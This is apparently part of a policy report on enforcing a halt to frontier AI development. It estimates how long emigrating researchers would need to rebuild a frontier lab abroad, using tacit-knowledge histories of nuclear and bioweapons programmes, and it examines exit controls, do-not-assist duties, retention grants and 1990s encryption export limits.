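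A funding limit also gave American scientists little reason to leave, because their research remained legal. The closest comparison to a halt would be emigration from countries that banned embryo research, which Vakili and colleagues did not measure. The low emigration from the United States should therefore not reassure members much about a halt. It is more relevant to a joint project, which could hire many of the researchers.

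In 2006 Japanese scientists reprogrammed adult mouse cells to behave much like embryonic ones. Human versions soon followed, and for many purposes researchers no longer needed the embryos that had caused the original dispute. The discovery came too late to explain the American recovery that began in 2004, but it reduced the pressure to relocate afterwards. Safer AI methods might also reduce the pressure on AI researchers to relocate if they delivered most of the benefits people expect from frontier models.

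## What it takes to rebuild a frontier lab abroad

AI researchers who emigrated without stealing anything would leave behind their employer's code, data, model weights and chips, and have to rebuild from memory. Redwood Research doubts that memorised expertise would be enough, but gives no reasons. Studies of earlier technologies give some idea of how much people can rebuild from memory.

### Building lasers from memory

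*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis) traces the idea of tacit knowledge to Michael Polanyi, a chemist in mid-twentieth-century Britain who observed that people know more than they can tell. The sociologist Harry Collins later studied how such knowledge spreads, using as his test case a new gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. For *The TEA Set* (1974), he interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to.

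Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although the inventors published papers and welcomed visitors. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had taken on someone who had worked there. Collins later told Physics Today that some people failed because, working from a circuit diagram, they naturally stood a heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the electrode too long for the laser to work. Those who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

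Experts could also mislead people without meaning to. One British laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes and got the impression that it had to machine the electrodes very precisely, which it found impossible. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape and an American one used aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

Anyone who had built the simplest version of the laser could build another in a few days. This is encouraging for emigrants, who would also be repeating work they had done before. But nobody has personally done every part of training a frontier model, whereas a single scientist could master the whole laser.

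Some skills take many years to spread. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes Russian measurements of a property of sapphire crystals that Western scientists could not repeat until 1999, about 20 years later. Collins attributes at least part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

### The British bomb

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi studied the same problem in nuclear weapons design. Their 1995 study, which became a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, drew on interviews with American weapons designers and on the histories of other countries' bomb programmes.

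Britain's atomic bomb programme is the closest parallel to a relocated lab. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The United States ended the collaboration in 1946 and kept the written records. The returning scientists helped to compile a manual from memory, and in 1947 Britain set out to copy the Nagasaki bomb. The work took five years, longer than the Americans had needed to invent the bomb. In 1944 planners had expected all atomic research, including reactors, to need fewer than 400 staff, but by 1952 more than 1,000 people were working on weapons alone.

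The British team could list the bomb's components but did not always know how to make them. None of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode. They also had to repeat experiments because the detailed results were still at Los Alamos. AI researchers would probably have the same difficulty, remembering that a method had worked at their old lab but not the exact settings.

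The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but nobody on its team had worked at Los Alamos. Copying the bomb took four years. The project's leader first asked for 70 people at the design centre but eventually needed many times that number.

Even full access to written knowledge did not guarantee success. The United States opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory, Livermore, in 1952. Its designers could read Los Alamos's files and use American stocks of nuclear material, but they chose to try new designs rather than copy old ones. Their first two tests failed, and none succeeded until March 1955.

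These histories do not show how many months an AI lab would need. MacKenzie and Spinardi warn against using them to estimate such times even for bombs, because every programme except Livermore also had to produce its own plutonium or uranium, and some had more money than others. Later programmes also knew that a bomb was possible and which approaches had worked.

A Livermore experiment in the 1960s suggests that design was not the hardest part of making a nuclear weapon. Nautilus describes how the laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from public information. They produced a credible design but did not have to build it, and building had caused most of the trouble in the national programmes.

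Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a weapons programme, but that it makes early failures more common and adds cost and time. Dennis also reports that even at the height of the Cold War the United States had only about 50 fully experienced weapon designers, each of whom had taken roughly ten years to train. Their counterparts in AI are the few hundred critical staff estimated by Scher and colleagues, who learn much faster because they can test an idea on a small model within hours.

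### Bioweapons and the cost of moving

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a weapons proliferation specialist, interviewed former American and Soviet bioweapons scientists. In Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she describes Vector, a Soviet facility founded in the 1970s. Vector recruited leading virologists, and experts from another weapons facility trained them, but they still needed about five years to learn the work. American veterans, who started with no experts to learn from, told her they had needed about two decades.

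Moving an established programme could also set it back. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, describes long delays and repeated failures when the United States and the Soviet Union transferred work between sites and teams. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had similar trouble after moving its laboratory from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons.

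Secrecy makes such problems worse by limiting who can talk to whom, according to *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012). A lab would avoid most of this if it worked openly under a host government's protection rather than hiding from members' intelligence agencies.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also noticed that former weapons scientists often said at first that a terrorist group could easily make a bioweapon. When she asked them to describe the process step by step, they kept adding skills and people the group would need, and became less sure. Emigrating AI researchers might be similarly overconfident about work that colleagues used to do for them.

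Rebuilding a lab abroad would probably be easier in AI than in biology. Living organisms behave unpredictably and respond to small differences in handling, whereas software usually behaves much the same on the same kind of chip in any country. The main things an AI team risks losing are judgement and the results of past experiments.

### The skills behind a training run

Training a frontier model takes at least five kinds of skill. Outsiders can learn a lot about each from published work, but experienced staff know things that are hard to find in print.

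| Skill | What outsiders can learn | What experienced staff add |
|---|---|---|
| Large-cluster engineering: keeping thousands of chips working on one job | Open training software and some reports on failures | Finding a fault quickly when a run slows or crashes |
| Data: collecting, filtering and mixing training material | Public datasets and filtering methods | Mixtures that worked, which even developers of open models often keep secret |
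| Pretraining: teaching a model to predict its data | Model designs and rules for balancing model size against data | Judging which small experiments will hold up in a large run |
| Reinforcement learning: rewarding a model for doing tasks well | Basic methods, including the one DeepSeek published with R1 | Tasks and scoring systems that the model cannot easily cheat |
| Evaluation: measuring what a model can do | Many public benchmarks | Private tests, and knowing when a good score is misleading |

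A large training run cannot finish without cluster engineering, though it gets less attention than research ideas. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 model recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on a cluster of about 16,000 chips, roughly one every three hours. Scientists who left without their engineers might know what to train but be unable to keep the run going.

What researchers remember probably matters most for data and reinforcement learning, where companies publish least. Law in Action's *Can AI Do That?* quotes a June 2025 Wall Street Journal article in which a researcher called what the best people know "tribal knowledge". The Journal added that this knowledge was almost impossible for others to copy. But it also described researchers from rival companies living in the same houses and discussing papers, so they must already share some of it.

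Some of what it takes to rebuild a frontier lab belongs to teams more than to individuals. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) notes that research programmes depend on trust and on people who have worked together for a long time, and that departures can interrupt projects. A host state would therefore gain more from fifty colleagues who left together than from fifty people with equally good records who had never worked together.

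### Labs that started almost from nothing

Several recent companies have had to assemble a team and train a model without an older lab's code or weights. The table shows how far they got.

| Lab | Founded | People and money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | April 2023 | Three founders from Google DeepMind and Meta; €105 million within months | After 8 months, a model about as good as OpenAI's year-old GPT-3.5 |
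| DeepSeek | July 2023 | About 200 people credited on its V3 model; backed by a hedge fund that already had about 10,000 chips | After 18 months, R1, close to OpenAI's best released reasoning model |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | March 2023 | Twelve founders; about $12 billion raised by the end of 2024 | After 23 months, Grok 3, among the best models of its day |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | About 20 staff and $3 billion by spring 2025 | No public model by the end of 2025 |
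| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | About 30 staff at launch; $2 billion raised | After 8 months, a tool for adapting existing models |

DeepSeek is the strongest evidence that a team can acquire the skills without veterans of American labs. It recruited mainly from Chinese universities and got close to the frontier in a year and a half by combining published methods with its own experiments, though its parent company already had several years of experience running large clusters.

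Mistral is more like a relocated lab, because its founders had trained language models at their previous employers. The company said it took three months to assemble a team, rebuild its training software and data pipeline, and produce its first small model. That was quick, but the model was far from the frontier, and Mistral has generally stayed behind the leaders since.

xAI had experienced founders and a great deal of money, and it installed its first 100,000 chips in Tennessee in 122 days. It still needed almost two years to produce a model that rivalled the best.

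Safe Superintelligence offers little evidence about what it takes to build a frontier lab, because it planned from the start not to release ordinary products. Thinking Machines shows that experienced founders and $2 billion are not enough to produce a frontier model quickly, though it may not have been trying to build one. Verdict reports that the company struggled to keep its senior staff. A lab in a small host state might lose fewer people to nearby rivals, but it would find those who left harder to replace.

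The table is biased towards success because it leaves out labs that gave up, such as Inflection and Adept, which lost their leaders to larger companies in 2024. All five labs in the table could also hire freely and seek investors worldwide, which a lab under sanctions could not.

### Catching up and going further

Copying a frontier model is cheaper than developing one. Epoch AI points out that developers spend so much computing power on exploration that a rival that learned what worked could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips in about two months and put the cost at $5.6 million, excluding its earlier experiments.

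Companies that follow the leaders still have to run their own experiments. In another analysis, Epoch AI finds that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, spend much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs. Epoch also doubts that learning from the leaders can make up for having a tenth of their computing power. Even a company that understood a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own, while the leaders kept improving.

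Emigrants would already know some of what MiniMax and Zhipu had to discover, including which ideas their old lab had tried and dropped. This knowledge goes out of date quickly while the frontier is moving, but it would stay useful for much longer under a halt. A team that caught up would have nobody left to follow, so to go further it would have to explore, as Livermore did, with a higher risk of expensive failures.

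### What AI agents change

AI agents now write most of the code at the leading labs. A relocated team could use them to rewrite training software, clean data and monitor experiments, so it would need fewer engineers than DeepSeek did in 2024. Agents can also supply some of the practical skills that a small group lacks, such as diagnosing network faults.

A relocated team that used AI agents would depend more on computing power, because it would need chips to run the agents as well as to train its own model. It would also depend on access to strong models. If companies in member states closed its accounts, it would have to run open models on its own chips. Epoch AI expects frontier abilities to become widely available in less than a year, so the team's agents would be somewhat worse than the best, but still useful.

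Agents might also reduce how much emigrants can reproduce from memory. An engineer who wrote a lab's training code by hand in 2022 probably remembers how it works, but one who supervised agents in 2026 may remember what the code was for and few of its details. The records of the agents' work would stay on the company's computers.

MacKenzie and Spinardi considered a similar question about machines that replace skilled work. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq bought furnaces, presses and weapons-related computer programs for its nuclear programme, but a shortage of skilled people still held it back. AI agents can replace more kinds of skill than a furnace can, but somebody still has to decide whether to stop a failing training run that has already used a month of computing time.

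### Starting from someone else's model

A relocated team could skip pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage, by starting from a good open model. It could then put its effort into reinforcement learning, where its inside knowledge might be most valuable. The open model's abilities would limit how far this could go, though nobody knows by how much. If developers in member states stopped releasing open models under a halt, the team could still use copies it had already downloaded.

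Stolen weights would change the situation far more. The thieves would have a frontier model as soon as they could get it running, perhaps within weeks if some of them had worked on the software that served it to customers. They could then use it as a research agent to help rebuild everything else. How much they remembered would then matter mainly for improving the model.

Redwood Research argues that the theft of model weights would be hard to hide, because a highly capable model that appeared without long training runs would look suspicious. That suspicion could help prosecutors, but it would not get the weights back. Guarding the weights may therefore matter more to members of the agreement than persuading any one researcher to stay.

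### An estimate

Adding up the stages of a rebuild gives a rough range for the total time. The table assumes that the team takes no code or weights, that chips are already running in the host state, and that the aim is to match the best model available when the team left. All the durations are guesses except that of the main training run, which is calculated from the number of chips, assuming 2 × 10^26 operations on H100s working at 40% of their rated speed.

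| | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced people who leave together | 150 | 60 | 20 |
| H100-equivalent chips available | 100,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Moving and hiring (months) | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Rebuilding software and data | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Repeating lost experiments | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Main training run | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Reinforcement learning and evaluation | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| One failed main run | 0 | 4 | 8 |
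| **Total from scratch (months)** | **10** | **24** | **45** |
| **Total from an open model (months)** | **5.5** | **11.5** | **20.5** |

Rebuilding a frontier lab from scratch would take about ten months in the fast case, two years in the middle case and just under four years in the slow case. The total in the last row excludes both main runs and halves the time for rebuilding and for repeating experiments. The middle total is close to the 23 months that xAI took. The fast case would be faster than both xAI and DeepSeek, and it would require 150 people with complementary skills to leave at about the same time, which members would probably notice.

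In the middle case, the 60 emigrants would need to cover all five skills, perhaps with 20 on the cluster and 10 on each of the others. They might hire another 90 people locally, for a total of 150, somewhat fewer than DeepSeek credited on V3. Good AI agents could considerably reduce the local hiring but would save less time. If they made rebuilding the software and data three times as fast, the total time in the middle case would fall only from 24 months to about 21.

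At $2 per chip-hour, 50,000 chips would cost about $1.8 billion over the two years. That is close to what Thinking Machines raised, and much less than the roughly $9.7 billion that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent in total in 2025. A buyer under sanctions would probably pay more.

The estimate depends on the size of the model. If the best model at the time of departure had taken 10^27 operations to train, the main training run in the middle case would last about 19 months. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are generally not worthwhile, partly because a developer that starts later can use better chips and methods. The team would have to find more chips, improve its methods, or settle for a weaker model.

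### Is memorised expertise enough?

The estimate supports Redwood's doubt if the other American labs keep working. In the middle case, a relocated team would spend two years matching a model that its competitors had long since replaced. Redwood makes an exception for a company that was already extremely far ahead, but even a long lead could disappear in two years. Britain's experience also suggests that experts underestimate how much their old laboratory's success depended on records and colleagues they no longer have.

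Under a halt, a two-year delay would matter much less, though it would still cost the team money and expose it to sanctions. DeepSeek shows that a capable group can roughly reach the frontier without having worked at a frontier lab. If the team could get chips, it could probably match the last frontier model eventually using memorised expertise. Whether the agreement's members could find and stop the team during the delay is a separate question.

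Emigrants might be able to join an AI company already working in a non-member state instead of starting a new lab. Such a company would have its own code, data and cluster engineers, and might lack only a few people who had seen a frontier run succeed. Dennis describes a similar case from the 1930s, when the physicist Merle Tuve wanted to build a cyclotron (an early particle accelerator) in Washington and hired a graduate of the Berkeley laboratory that had invented it. Joining an existing company would remove most of the early stages in the table, and ten emigrants could make a difference there that they could not make on their own.

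## Legal limits on researchers who want to leave

Ten emigrating researchers could noticeably strengthen an AI company in a non-member state, so members of an agreement would want some way to keep researchers from taking their expertise to such companies. Members could forbid certain researchers to leave, let people leave but make it a crime to help with banned work anywhere in the world (a do-not-assist duty), or pay researchers to do something else.

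### China's exit controls

China has long controlled the foreign travel of nuclear scientists, prominent academics and managers of state firms. In May 2026 Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent* reported that the government had extended these controls to private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. Selected founders, researchers and executives now need government approval to go abroad. Officials choose them partly for their importance to the country, regardless of rank or employer. Before this, some AI engineers had to report foreign trips but did not always need permission.

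A second Bloomberg report, in September, said that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now also need approval to travel abroad, even for short trips, according to 黃's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026). Executives whose families have to stay behind have a strong reason to return. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) adds that the government plans to lengthen the list of people it restricts.

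Both reports rest on anonymous sources. Nobody has published the list or said how many people are on it, and China's industry ministry did not answer Bloomberg's questions in May.

China's published rules are narrower. Its regulations on outbound investment took effect on 1 July 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *China Issues New Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026), Article 13 bars investors from transferring controlled technology abroad without permission, including by relocating technical staff, giving guidance across borders or training people overseas. Some investors may previously have seen those activities as a legal grey area. "Investors" includes individual founders in China, sometimes even foreign ones. If Manus's technology was controlled, this rule could have stopped the company's move to Singapore, whereas the law Beijing used applied only once Meta had bought the company.

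A regulation on exit and entry followed on 15 September. Under Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), the commerce ministry and other departments can stop a citizen from leaving if that person has broken export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The other exit bans in the article last from six months to three years, but Zhou (2026) points out in *China's new exit and entry regulation* that this one has no fixed time limit. Officials must normally give written reasons and explain how to challenge the ban, but they can withhold both if national security might suffer.

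Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers who analysed the regulation's text, conclude that officials can ban people from leaving only if there has been a violation, not merely because of their occupation or employer. The regulation therefore does not explain the approval requirement that Bloomberg described, whose legal basis remains unclear. Song and Guan advise companies to take particular care when a core team relocates or an employee joins a foreign competitor. As of 6 November, Timewell (2026) had found no reported use of the new power.

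China's export law may soon cover more AI technologies. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) describes a draft list from October that would restrict or ban the export of 23 AI technologies. The restrictions could cover models with 2 trillion or more parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model), a size that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed. An engineer who explained to a foreign employer how to train such a model might then break export law and could lose the right to travel.

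| Measure | Date | Who is affected | How it is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before foreign travel | Reported May 2026 | Selected staff of private AI firms | Anonymous sources |
| Approval for family travel | Reported September 2026 | Some spouses and children | Anonymous sources |
| Outbound investment regulation | In force 1 July 2026 | Investors, including individual founders | Published text |
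| Exit and entry regulation | In force 15 September 2026 | Citizens who break technology export rules | Published text |
| Wider list of controlled AI technologies | Draft of October 2026 | Anyone exporting them | Published draft |

It is too early to tell how well these controls work. They can hold only people who are still in China or who come back, as with the exit ban on two of Manus's founders. They also do little to stop people from helping a foreign lab remotely, although the investment regulation forbids some of this help.

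### Duties that follow the researcher

Under Article VIII of the MIRI draft, as MIRI summarises it, members would make it illegal for their people and organisations to fund, host, supervise, teach, publish, equip or otherwise enable banned research anywhere. The draft does not rely on exit bans. A researcher could emigrate to a non-member and work as a doctor or web designer, but not on a frontier model.

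To enforce the duty, a member state would have to learn what the researcher was doing abroad, prove it, and take the researcher into custody. The draft provides for interviews with researchers and for auditors inside selected organisations, which might reveal a plan to leave. It also offers protection and asylum to people who report violations. Once the researcher was in a host state, members could arrest them only if the host cooperated or the researcher travelled. The risk of arrest grows with the number of members. An emigrant would only have to avoid some countries if membership were small, but if most countries belonged, the emigrant could not safely attend a foreign conference, visit parents at home or change planes in a member's airport.

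The duty also needs a legal connection between the member and the researcher. Many people at American AI labs are citizens of other countries. If one of them went home to a non-member, a duty based on citizenship would not apply. Members could extend the duty to anyone who had worked at a frontier lab on their territory, but the researcher's own government might well reject that claim of jurisdiction.

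### The US persons rule

The closest working precedent comes from the chip industry. On 7 October 2022 BIS, the American export-control agency, published new restrictions on China that required "US persons" to get a licence before supporting the development or production of advanced chips at certain factories there. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, American companies, and anyone in the United States. The rule could apply to an American engineer in Wuhan who used no American equipment or software. The measures took effect in stages over two weeks (Arnold & Porter, 2022). The restriction on people began on 12 October, five days after publication.

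Companies reacted almost immediately. The American equipment makers Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research withdrew their American staff from China, according to Evertiq. Che reported in the South China Morning Post, citing a single unnamed source, that the Chinese equipment maker Naura had told its American engineers to stop development work at once. TechSpot's *Chinese chipmaker YMTC is asking American employees to leave the company* relays a Financial Times report that the memory-chip maker YMTC was forcing out American citizens and green-card holders, some of whom had been essential to its technical progress. Simon Yang had stepped down as YMTC's chief executive just before the rule, according to TrendForce's *If U.S. Intensifies Sanctions, Yangtze Memory’s Efforts at Tech Catch Up*.

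There is no reliable count of how many left. In *Biden’s chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China’s semiconductor firms*, Gordon (2022) thought the rule could affect hundreds of executives. The Wall Street Journal counted 43 senior executives with American citizenship at 16 listed Chinese chip companies.

Some people changed roles without leaving their company. The South China Morning Post reported that two American citizens left the board of Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC), a toolmaker in Shanghai, but one stayed on as deputy general manager. Shen reported that two more gave up their status as core technical staff but remained employees. All four cited personal reasons. An official who counted board resignations would have overestimated how much expertise AMEC lost.

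AMEC's founder, Gerald Yin, changed his citizenship instead. The company's 2022 annual report listed him as American and its 2024 report listed him as Chinese, according to Yicai Global's *Yin Zhiyao, the founder of China Micro Semiconductor, renounced his American citizenship* (2025). Yin kept his position, and GMT Eight's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (January 2026) reported that he planned to sell some of his shares to pay tax arising from the change. Zhang (2025), in *China Semiconductor CEO Renounces U.S. Citizenship Amid Intensifying Tech Tensions with Washington*, suggests that Yin may have had reasons beyond compliance. An American rule based on citizenship does little to restrict someone who has given it up and works outside the United States.

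The rule shows that a legal duty not to assist can make people leave their jobs within days, even in a rival country whose government opposes it. It worked so quickly partly because the Chinese companies wanted to comply, since they still hoped to buy American equipment, and because most of the Americans wanted to be able to go home. A lab that had moved abroad to defy an agreement would have less reason to comply. The rule also did not stop YMTC, which went on to make denser memory chips without its American staff.

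### Paying scientists to stay

After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, inflation nearly wiped out the wages of tens of thousands of weapons scientists. Western governments feared that Iran, Iraq or North Korea would hire them. In October 1992, Russian security officers at a Moscow airport stopped about 60 missile specialists and relatives who were on their way to North Korea.

The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed that year to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. From 1994 it paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research, sending tax-free grants directly to individuals so that their institutes could not keep the money. Over about 15 years it spent roughly $800 million and involved more than 70,000 scientists and technicians, which works out to only about $11,000 per person, including equipment. A sister centre opened in Kyiv,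 and the US Department of Energy ran a separate programme that tried to create commercial jobs.

The best evidence that Western grants helped comes from a survey of 602 Russian scientists that Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber published in 2005. About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Scientists who had received Western grants were significantly less willing to do so. But the survey measured what scientists said, not what they did, and grant recipients may have differed from other scientists in ways the researchers could not fully correct for.

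American government auditors were harsher about the Energy Department's programme. In 1999 they found that only 37 per cent of its spending had reached the former Soviet Union, while American national laboratories had kept about half. In 2007 they examined a large sample of projects and found that more than half of the scientists paid had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. The programme was also partly preserving the weapons expertise it was meant to disperse, since officials at ten Russian and Ukrainian institutes told the auditors that the money helped to recruit young scientists and keep the institutes open.

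Few former Soviet scientists are known to have joined foreign weapons programmes. One probable exception is a specialist who, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency, worked in Iran from about 1996 to 2002 after a career in his home country's nuclear weapons programme. The grants don't fully explain the low number, because Russia also kept some travel restrictions on people who knew state secrets, and most scientists probably never wanted to move to countries such as North Korea.

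MIRI proposes something similar for AI, with paid posts in safer research that would also make former developers more expensive for a host state to hire. Members could afford this. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies have 5,000 technical staff. Paying each of them $1 million a year, a figure invented for illustration, would cost $5 billion, about half of what Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure in a quarter. Many leading researchers earn more than $1 million.

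But a small grant made a big difference to scientists in Russia because they were poor, and frontier AI researchers are not. A rich host could also concentrate its money on a few people. With $1 billion, it could offer 20 researchers $50 million each, and members could not match such offers for everyone who might receive one. Paid posts would probably keep most researchers at home, but not the few a host wanted most.

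### A. Q. Khan

The case of the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan shows how badly such limits can fail. From 1972 he worked for a Dutch engineering firm that served Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. His employers let him see and translate secret designs. In December 1975 he went to Pakistan on leave with copies of designs and the names of suppliers, and he stayed there. By the early 1980s Pakistan could make highly enriched uranium, and Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

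A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because prosecutors had not served the summons properly. The conviction would have made little difference even if it had stood, since Pakistan treated Khan as a national hero. When he confessed in 2004 to selling nuclear technology, Pakistan's president pardoned him.

Any of the three measures might have failed to stop A. Q. Khan. He was not a Dutch citizen, so a duty based on citizenship would not have covered him. He had offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister after India's 1974 nuclear test, so a better salary in Amsterdam might not have changed his mind. The Dutch could have arrested him before he left, since his colleagues were already suspicious. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan because it wanted to watch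 him.

The documents and supplier list Khan brought to Pakistan spared his team much of the work of rebuilding tacit knowledge, which made him more useful than a scientist relying on memory alone. For the same reason, guarding model weights and code would make an emigrating researcher less useful to a host state.

### The right to leave

Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. States may restrict this right by law when necessary for certain purposes, including national security and public order. The United States has ratified the covenant. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it.

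The security exception is narrow. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the covenant, wrote in 1999 that a state may not stop people from leaving merely because they hold state secrets. The European Court of Human Rights applied similar reasoning in *Bartik v. Russia* (2006), after Russia had refused a passport to a former rocket engineer for years after he resigned. The court found a violation and observed that he could have passed on secrets without going abroad. This point applies even more strongly to AI researchers, who could send secrets from a laptop.

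A government that believed superintelligence might kill everyone could argue that what these researchers know is more dangerous than any previous state secret. That is a serious argument for temporarily barring a particular person from leaving when they are about to join a banned project. There is some precedent for this even in the United States, where the Supreme Court ruled in 1981 that the government could revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing agents abroad. The argument is weak as a reason to make thousands of people get approval whenever they go abroad, since many of them would only be going on holiday.

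The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* calls controls as extensive as China's unthinkable for Western governments, and argues that the freedom to leave helped make their countries scientific hubs. It suggests milder conditions for researchers with publicly funded training, such as cooling-off periods, repayment clauses and reports on later jobs. A do-not-assist duty also fits Article 12 much better than an exit ban, because it restricts what people work on rather than where they live.

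### Free speech and the meaning of "banned research"

The duty also raises a free speech problem, because Article VIII would forbid teaching and publishing, among other activities. American courts would probably be suspicious of a law that made it a crime to publish a paper on training methods, and the Constitution may protect computer code as well.

Direct help to a particular foreign project is easier to restrict. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, even for peaceful purposes. The ban left people free to express their views independently of those groups. A law against advising a relocated lab could follow that model, although the court might defer less to the government if the lab had no connection with violence.

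Researchers must also be able to tell what is illegal. The US persons rule could rely on physical thresholds, such as the number of layers in a memory chip. It still caused widespread concern among chip firms and researchers, and Export Compliance Daily reported that officials later had to "refine and better focus" it. AI algorithms have no equivalent of a layer count, and a method for training medical models more cheaply might also make frontier models cheaper to train.

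Members could reduce the uncertainty by starting with a rule based on computing power. The rule would forbid their citizens to work for any organisation that trains a model using more computing power than the agreed limit, or to advise it on that training. It would not restrict publication. It would also miss researchers who work only on algorithms, which is a real gap if algorithms keep improving. But it would cover most of the staff a relocated lab needs, and a court could apply it.

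### Leaving before the door closes

Controls may also drive away the people they are meant to keep. Bloomberg suggested that China's approval requirement could force ambitious engineers to choose between staying home and going abroad earlier in their careers. heise's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* adds that Chinese companies could become less attractive employers. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) reports the view of Damien Ma, director of Carnegie China, that incentives matter more than coercion.

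The United States offers some evidence of how strongly researchers react to official suspicion. From 2018 it delayed visas for Chinese students and prosecuted several Chinese researchers, though many of the prosecutions collapsed. In a 2021 survey cited by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), 42 per cent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt racially profiled by the government. Yet of 100 leading AI researchers of Chinese origin who were at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025 and only ten were in China, according to Carnegie tracking reported in Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US*. But those who stayed could continue their research, which they could not do under a halt.

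An exit ban may eventually reduce the total number of researchers who leave, even if it causes a rush at first. As an invented example, suppose 50 researchers a year would normally leave for non-members. News of a coming ban raises that to 150 for one year, and the ban then cuts it to 10. With 40 fewer departures a year, the ban would make up for the extra 100 after two and a half years. This calculation overstates the ban's benefit, because those who rush to leave are probably the most determined, and under a halt they could do the most harm in those first years.

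A do-not-assist duty gives people less reason to leave before it takes effect, because it applies to them wherever they are. Leaving early would help only those who meant to change citizenship or settle permanently where they could not be arrested. BIS also avoided a rush to leave by giving only five days' notice. Members of an agreement could not do the same, because they would probably negotiate it for months or years while the industry watched. They could, however, start offering paid research posts during the talks, before a ban gave anyone a reason to leave.

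## Cryptography: when the restricted thing is information

Controls on researchers do nothing about information that has already left the country. The United States ran into this problem in the 1990s, when it tried to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. An encryption program is text that anyone can copy, so the episode shows how export controls work on something with no physical form.

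### The 40-bit limit

After the Second World War the US government classed all encryption as a munition. Diffie and Landau explain in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000) that an exporter needed a separate licence for each product and customer, and that getting one could take months. The State Department decided each application on the advice of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Officials had to refuse any export they judged militarily unwise, even if the buyer could get the same thing elsewhere.

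The NSA had also wanted to control research. When academics began publishing important work on encryption in the 1970s, the agency hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits. The committee proposed only that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA for comment. The government then relied on controlling products.

In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, to speed up approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. A bit is a 0 or a 1, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer of the time could try every 40-bit key in about a month. The table extends this estimate to longer keys.

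| Key length | Why it mattered | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | American export limit from 1992 | 1.1 trillion | 1 month |
| 56 bits | American export limit from 1998 | 7 × 10^16 | 5,500 years |
| 64 bits | International limit agreed in 1998 | 2 × 10^19 | 1.4 million years |
| 128 bits | What customers had come to expect | 3 × 10^38 | 3 × 10^25 years |

Many computers can share the work, so 65,536 of them could break a 56-bit key in a month. But even a machine a billion times as fast as the 1992 computer would need almost two million times the age of the universe to break a 128-bit key.

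The limit also weakened encryption inside the United States, where strong encryption was legal. American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad, and selling two versions of a product was expensive. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, the Clinton administration deliberately used export rules to influence what Americans could buy at home.

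### Developers who were already abroad

Most of the strong encryption available outside the United States came from people who had never worked in the country. OpenBSD, a free operating system run from Canada since 1995, included strong encryption written outside the United States. Canada let people export freely available encryption software, so users anywhere could download it.

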